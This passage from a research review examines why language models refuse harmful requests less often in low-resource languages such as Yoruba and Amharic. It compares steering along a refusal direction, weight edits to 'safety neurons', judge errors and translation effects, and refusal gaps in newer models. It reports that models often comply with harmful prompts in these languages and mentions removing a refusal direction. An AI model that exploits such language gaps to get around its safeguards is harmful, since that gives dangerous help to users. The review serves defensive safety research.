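Other tests of the classifier support this reading. Estimating a new direction from a few target-language examples usually worked worse than keeping the high-resource direction and using those examples to set its threshold. In Gemma, examples from one low-resource language helped almost as much in the others. The average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.912 when the examples and test prompts were in the same language and 0.908 when they were in different ones. In Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628, so the correction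 seems to vary more between languages.

Conditional steering is less direct evidence than the equal push in Sarvam-30B, because the classifier distinguishes the prompts and the model only has to respond to the push. The results show that Qwen's activations contain enough information to sort these prompts, but not that Qwen's own refusal mechanism used it. The classifier may also depend partly on topic and style.

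### The failures that remain

Aziz and colleagues sorted the harmful prompts that the models still answered into two groups. In a classifier error, the classifier labelled the prompt harmless, so the method never added the direction. In a persistent failure, the method added the direction, but the model answered anyway.

| Model | Harmful prompts labelled harmful | Refused after the addition | Remaining failures: classifier errors | Remaining failures: persistent |
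|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6% | 99% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 61% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 70% | 32.2% | 67.8% |

Gemma refuses almost every harmful prompt that receives the direction, so its refusal mechanism clearly works in these languages but wasn't getting a strong enough signal. This is what we would expect if Gemma represents harm without that representation triggering refusal. Weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts could still explain some of the classifier's errors, because the prompts that Gemma still answered lie closer to the classifier's boundary than those the method corrected. Aziz and colleagues think a better threshold would fix most of these errors, but it can do so only where harmful and harmless scores don't overlap.

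Qwen is harder to explain because it still failed to refuse nearly a third of the prompts labelled harmful after a generous addition of the missing signal, so a low harmfulness score can't be the whole problem. The clearest case is Amharic, where Qwen refused only 38% of the harmful prompts that the classifier caught, and persistent failures made up 52.1% of all the harmful prompts.

A failure at a later step, between the harm signal and the reply, would explain this. Kompella and Mahajan found that models use different late components for refusal in different languages, which is one possible mechanism. Poor comprehension would also explain it, because the judge counts garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals. If Qwen can barely write Amharic, steering may replace one incoherent reply with another.

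AdaSteer got Qwen to refuse most prompts in Amharic, so the refusal step probably doesn't fail completely. AdaSteer uses a separate rejection direction as well as a harmfulness direction, so Qwen may respond to a refusal signal in Amharic even when a harm signal has little effect. However, Qwen refused harmless prompts even more often than harmful ones, and some of those replies may just have been statements that it couldn't understand the prompt.

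Qwen's failures also differ between languages. Persistent failures make up 77% of the prompts that Qwen still answers in Amharic and 71% in Swahili, but only 11% in Burmese, where the classifier misses most of these prompts. Weak separation is therefore a likelier explanation in Burmese than in Amharic. Fragmentation doesn't predict which kind of failure occurs, because Amharic and Burmese both break into many pieces while Swahili does not.

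Without steering, Qwen refused harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts at almost the same rate. Conditional steering raised its selectivity from 3.7 to 38.6 points, so its activations did contain a usable distinction between the two. But harmless refusal also rose, from 39.8% to 48.6%. Either the classifier mislabelled many harmless Yoruba prompts, or Qwen refuses them for reasons that removing the direction doesn't affect, such as not understanding the language.

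Aziz and colleagues also tested steering without a classifier, adding the direction to every prompt to measure how much refusal it can produce. They used harmful prompts from IndoSafety in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The table compares the results with those from the unmodified models and from conditional steering.

| Model | Unmodified | Conditional steering | Direction always added |
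|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.9% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 68.1% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.2% | 60.4% | 62.4% |

Even when the direction was always added, Qwen and Llama still answered roughly 30% to 40% of the harmful prompts. These failures were more common on prompts about sensitive regional subjects, at 39.4% in Qwen and 49.8% in Llama, although the classifier missed only about 3% of those prompts. A better classifier would therefore help little. The addition may be the wrong size for some prompts, or refusal in these models may require something other than a stronger signal along this direction.

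### Mapping activations onto the English pattern

If a model represents harm along a different direction in low-resource languages than in English, strengthening the signal won't be enough and the activations have to be realigned. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) argue this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. They identified "safety neurons", units in the model that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced unsafe replies in several languages, but by widely varying amounts. Low-resource languages also shared fewer safety neurons with English than high-resource languages did.

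Liang and colleagues infer that amplification mostly enlarges a mismatched pattern in such languages. Their alternative is to change the weights of the safety neurons by a matrix $\Delta W$ that minimizes

$$\lVert X_{\text{low}}\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert X_{\text{safe}}\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

Here $X_{\text{low}}$ contains activations from harmful low-resource prompts, $X_{\text{safe}}$ contains activations from harmless prompts, and $D$ is the difference between the harmful prompts' current safety-neuron pattern and the English one. The first term moves harmful prompts towards the English pattern, the second limits how much the edit affects harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms, and another constraint limits the edit to a few directions.

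On a set of 313 harmful prompts, the edit reduced Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe replies from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 48 to 24 in Hebrew. In two small Llama models, unsafe replies also fell in Bengali but rose slightly in Hebrew, from 109 to 115 in one model and from 39 to 46 in the other.

These reductions are only weak evidence of misalignment. The edit can strengthen the signal as well as redirect it, so, much like training on the spatial margin gap, it should also help if harmful prompts already move in the right direction but not far enough. The edit also helped most where there was little to realign. If it worked mainly by correcting a mismatch with English, English should have gained the least, but in Qwen2.5-7B, unsafe replies fell by 81% in English, 77% in Japanese and only 39% in Bengali.

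Another problem is that Liang and colleagues counted unsafe replies, so incoherent answers count as successes along with refusals. They checked that the edited models could still solve maths problems and answer general-knowledge questions, but did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. Comparing the edit with plain amplification, at settings where both produce the same refusal rate on harmless requests, would show whether low-resource prompts need a new direction or only a stronger signal.

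## How much of the gap is translation, judging and choice of model?

All four explanations try to account for refusal rates, which depend on how researchers translated the prompts, labelled the replies and chose the models. An error in any of these steps could change the size of the gap or make one explanation look stronger than it is.

### Two counts of Yoruba refusals

Two studies, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Aziz and colleagues, each gave the same three models 572 harmful PolyRefuse prompts in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues used WildGuard to label English translations of the replies, while Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the replies in the original language. Neither study compares its results with the other's, but subtracting Aziz and colleagues' refusal rates from 100% gives comparable compliance rates.

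| Model | Yoruba, WildGuard | Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini | English, WildGuard | English, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.6% | 33.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% | 56.5% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 79.2% | 1.9% | 7.3% |

Both counts rank the models in the same order in Yoruba and show a large gap between Yoruba and English, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the study. For Gemma, the gap is 56 points by WildGuard's labels and 31 by GPT-4o-mini's. The corresponding gaps are 64 and 46 points for Qwen, and 81 and 72 for Llama.

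Either judge could be wrong. Machine translation may make a clumsy Yoruba refusal unrecognizable to WildGuard, and GPT-4o-mini may mistake an evasive Yoruba reply for a refusal.

The prompts may also differ. Aziz and colleagues kept PolyRefuse's original languages, so they probably used the same Yoruba text. However, both studies translated their prompts back into English and scored how close the meaning was to the original. Yoruba scored 72 out of 100 for Wang and colleagues but 92 for Aziz and colleagues, while scores for the other languages rose by only 5 to 10 points. Aziz and colleagues may have had better Yoruba prompts, or just a better tool for translating them back.

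Another possible difference is the length of the replies. Aziz and colleagues stopped each reply after 128 tokens. By Somide's token counts, 128 tokens from Llama is about 107 words in English, 44 in Yoruba and 11 in Amharic. Eleven words are usually enough to recognize a refusal but rarely enough to tell a harmful answer from an irrelevant one.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Aziz and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels by hand on 600 replies, 100 from each low-resource language. Half of the replies were to harmful prompts. The annotators saw the original exchange, the English version of the prompt and a machine translation of the reply, and they agreed with 92.5% of the labels.

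That figure is high partly because most of the replies were not refusals. A judge that never reported a refusal would have scored 79%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. It was 0.787 overall and ranged from 0.925 in Swahili to 0.630 in Burmese, with Yoruba at 0.750.

In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had reported a refusal that the annotators did not see. Aziz and colleagues warn that their refusal rates are therefore probably too high. But the errors affect harmful and harmless prompts differently, as a standard correction shows:

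$$r = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

Here $o$ is the reported refusal rate and $r$ is the corrected rate. $s$ is the share of real refusals that the judge recognized (89.8%), and $f$ is the share of other replies that it wrongly called refusals (6.8%).

| Case | Harmful refusal, reported | Harmful refusal, corrected | Harmless refusal, reported | Harmless refusal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource average | 43.9% | 44.7% | 9.8% | 3.7% |
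| Qwen in Yoruba | 43.5% | 44.3% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen in Amharic | 4.4% | 0% | 5.4% | 0% |

The correction assumes the same error rates for every language and both kinds of prompt, which is unlikely, so only large changes are informative. The average refusal rate for harmful prompts barely changes, because missed refusals and responses wrongly labelled as refusals nearly cancel out. The average for harmless prompts falls by more than half. Labelling errors may therefore partly explain why refusals of harmless prompts rise in low-resource languages, a rise that is hard to reconcile with a fixed refusal threshold.

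Qwen's results in Amharic are even less reliable, since labelling errors could account for every apparent refusal. The refusals seem unrelated to the prompt's harmfulness, but random errors by the judge would produce the same pattern. The results are therefore weak evidence that the model's harmfulness score has no influence on refusal. If uncorrected, these errors bias the results towards the weak-separation and comprehension explanations.

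The same errors can't explain why Qwen refuses 39.8% of harmless prompts in Yoruba. They probably don't explain most of the disagreement with WildGuard either. The two studies differ by 15 points on average, but the annotators rejected only 9 of the 100 Yoruba labels, and some of those were probably missed refusals.

### Other judges

Aziz and colleagues also relabelled the models' replies with two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard covers four of the low-resource languages: Swahili, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. The table shows averages across the three models.

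| Refusal rate | High-resource, GPT-4o-mini | High-resource, Qwen3Guard | Four low-resource, GPT-4o-mini | Four low-resource, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 87.9% | 90.8% | 47.7% | 49.4% |
| Harmless prompts | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.9% | 13.1% |

The gap in refusal of harmful prompts is about 40 points whether GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3Guard judges the replies. The refusal rate on harmless prompts is much less certain. For Qwen, it is 14 to 18 points higher in Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala with Qwen3Guard's labels than with GPT-4o-mini's. The human annotators found that GPT-4o-mini already labels too many replies as refusals, so Qwen3Guard is probably wrong about many of these replies. Still, any claim about selectivity in these languages depends partly on the judge.

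The smaller drop between high- and medium-resource languages is less certain. In Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Thai, which PolyGuard covers, the models refuse about 9 points less often than in the high-resource languages according to GPT-4o-mini's labels, but about 3 points less often according to PolyGuard's.

The judges' labels differ most for Llama in Japanese and Korean. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts was 57% in Japanese and 51% in Korean when judged by GPT-4o-mini, but about 95% in both when judged by PolyGuard. With WildGuard's labels in Wang and colleagues' study, the rates were 75% and 71%. Llama's apparent weakness in Japanese may therefore be largely due to labelling. PolyGuard covers none of the six low-resource languages, and there are no results from either classifier for Amharic or Yoruba.

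### Invalid replies

Under its instructions, GPT-4o-mini counts most unusable replies as non-refusals. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rule like this can matter. Qin and colleagues trained models to respond to prompts in other languages as the same models do when they also see the English version and are told to reason in English. GPT-4o then sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and invalid, and Qin and colleagues counted both unsafe and invalid replies as successful attacks.

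Before training, the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B in Swahili was 94.9%. After one version of the training, it was 63.8%, of which 57.1 points were invalid replies and only 6.7 points were unsafe ones. The trained model reasoned safely in English but then failed to produce a valid reply in Swahili, which Qin and colleagues attribute to its weak ability to write the language.

They add that only the Qwen models have this problem, and only in Swahili. Invalid replies are negligible for the other models and languages they tested. The exception matters here because Qwen2.5-7B seldom refuses harmful Swahili prompts in Aziz and colleagues' study, and some of the replies it gives instead of refusing may be invalid too.

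Counting invalid replies as compliance favours the explanation that models represent harm but don't refuse, because a model that can barely write a language will produce few clear refusals in it, whatever its activations contain. It also hides evidence of poor comprehension, though an invalid reply doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the prompt, since a model may understand a language that it writes badly.

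Even a coherent reply that WildGuard labels as compliance may be harmless. In Ivanova's study, Qwen2.5-14B complied with about 24% of harmful Belarusian prompts, but the attack success rate was 16%. Wang and colleagues describe a Korean reply in which Gemma, with its refusal direction removed, accepted a harmful request but then wrote something with a positive message. They consider such cases fairly rare.

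### Harm lost in translation

A machine translator can make a harmful prompt less harmful. It may choose the wrong sense of a key word, replace a blunt term with a vague one, or drop the phrase that reveals what the user intends. The dataset still labels the prompt as harmful, so a model that gives a reasonable answer to it counts as unsafe. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Shukla and colleagues found some kinds of harmful content often change meaning in translation, and that Ge and colleagues designed a method to preserve toxicity when translating safety data.

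Translation errors bias the evidence towards the weak-separation explanation. Suppose a model ranks every truly harmful prompt above every harmless one, but three in ten of the prompts labelled harmful became harmless in translation. Those prompts score above a random harmless prompt only half the time, so AUC falls from 1 to 0.85 even though the model has represented every prompt correctly.

Translation can also change the form of a request. One English prompt from Wang and colleagues opens with a command, but the Polish version opens with a noun meaning "the creation of" and the Korean version is a statement. Two of Ivanova's three published Bashkir examples also turn a command into a noun. All three models refuse most harmful prompts in Polish, so this change doesn't prevent refusal in a language they handle well. It could matter more in Bashkir, where a model may be less able to infer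 what the user wants.

Back-translation checks suggest that translation loses a modest amount of meaning. In all 22 languages that Aziz and colleagues translated, harmful prompts came back slightly less similar to the originals than harmless ones did, with the largest difference, 3.5 points, in Khmer. In Wang and colleagues' data, the Yoruba prompts had the lowest score for meaning but shared more of their exact wording with the originals than the Thai or Korean prompts did. That could happen if the translator got most of each sentence right but mistranslated an important word.

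However, these similarity scores don't closely match refusal rates. Khmer has the lowest score in Aziz and colleagues' check, at 88, yet Llama refuses more harmful prompts in Khmer than in any other low-resource language. Amharic scores 92, about the same as Korean, but Llama refuses 9.8% of harmful prompts in Amharic and 50.5% in Korean. An average can still hide serious mistakes in a minority of prompts.

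Ivanova checked the new translations manually, using knowledge of related languages. This check was weakest for Bashkir, where it relied on a background in Turkish and familiarity with Russian loanwords. Tajik has the highest compliance rate, but if poor translation were the main cause of compliance, Bashkir would most likely have the highest rate. The Tajik check was also limited, because a Persian reader can miss errors that a Tajik speaker would notice.

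Human translations are the strongest evidence that the gap is real. Native speakers corrected TukaBench's direct translations, and models still refused far fewer harmful prompts in Yoruba than in English. Native speakers also translated MultiJail, one of the datasets that Qin and colleagues used. Before any extra training, the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B was 70% in Swahili and between 11% and 23% in Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Machine translation cannot explain that difference and, according to Qin and colleagues, neither can invalid replies. The rate was only 14% in Bengali, which they also class as low-resource, so the failure does not extend to every low-resource language.

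### Newer and larger models

Most of the studies that examined activations used open models from 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Doubling the size within one family narrows the gap between languages only a little. By WildGuard's labels, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 complied 12.5 points less often in Yoruba than the 7-billion-parameter version. It also complied 4.7 points less often in English, so the gap narrowed by about 8 points.

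Switching to a different generation of a model can make a bigger difference. Akinode and colleagues tested several generations of the same model families on TukaBench. The table shows their results for harmful prompts. Replies not counted in the table were deflections.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
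| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 17.8% | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 60.7% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 83.1% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Grok 3 | 59.4% | 45.8% | 32.8% | 31.5% |
| Grok 4 | 72.1% | 78.7% | 23.1% | 9.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.7% | 78.1% | 17.9% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 43.4% | 13.9% | 32.6% |

The refusal gap in OpenAI's models shrinks from 39 points in GPT-3.5 to 18 in GPT-4o and 8 in GPT-5.2. The last figure may be a little too small, because removing the prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused lowers its English refusal rate. Grok 4 refuses more often in the African languages than in English, and Grok 4.3 refuses at almost the same rate in both. A large refusal gap is therefore avoidable, at least in the better-resourced African languages that TukaBench covers.

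Recent models can still have a large refusal gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 refuses barely half as often in the African languages as in English, and its share of harmful answers more than doubles. Gemini 3.1 Pro also refuses much less often, but its share of harmful answers hardly changes, so its refusal gap is a poor measure of how much dangerous help it gives. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 give noticeably more harmful answers in the African languages. These totals combine all the prompt sets, but harmful answers did rise on the direct translations.

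The small models from 2024 know so little of these languages that their results probably overstate how much comprehension and tokenization matter in stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave substantive harmful answers to about a third of the prompts in the African languages, so it must have understood many of the requests it failed to refuse. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models, so they can't yet test whether these answers come from weak separation or from a harm signal that fails to trigger refusal.
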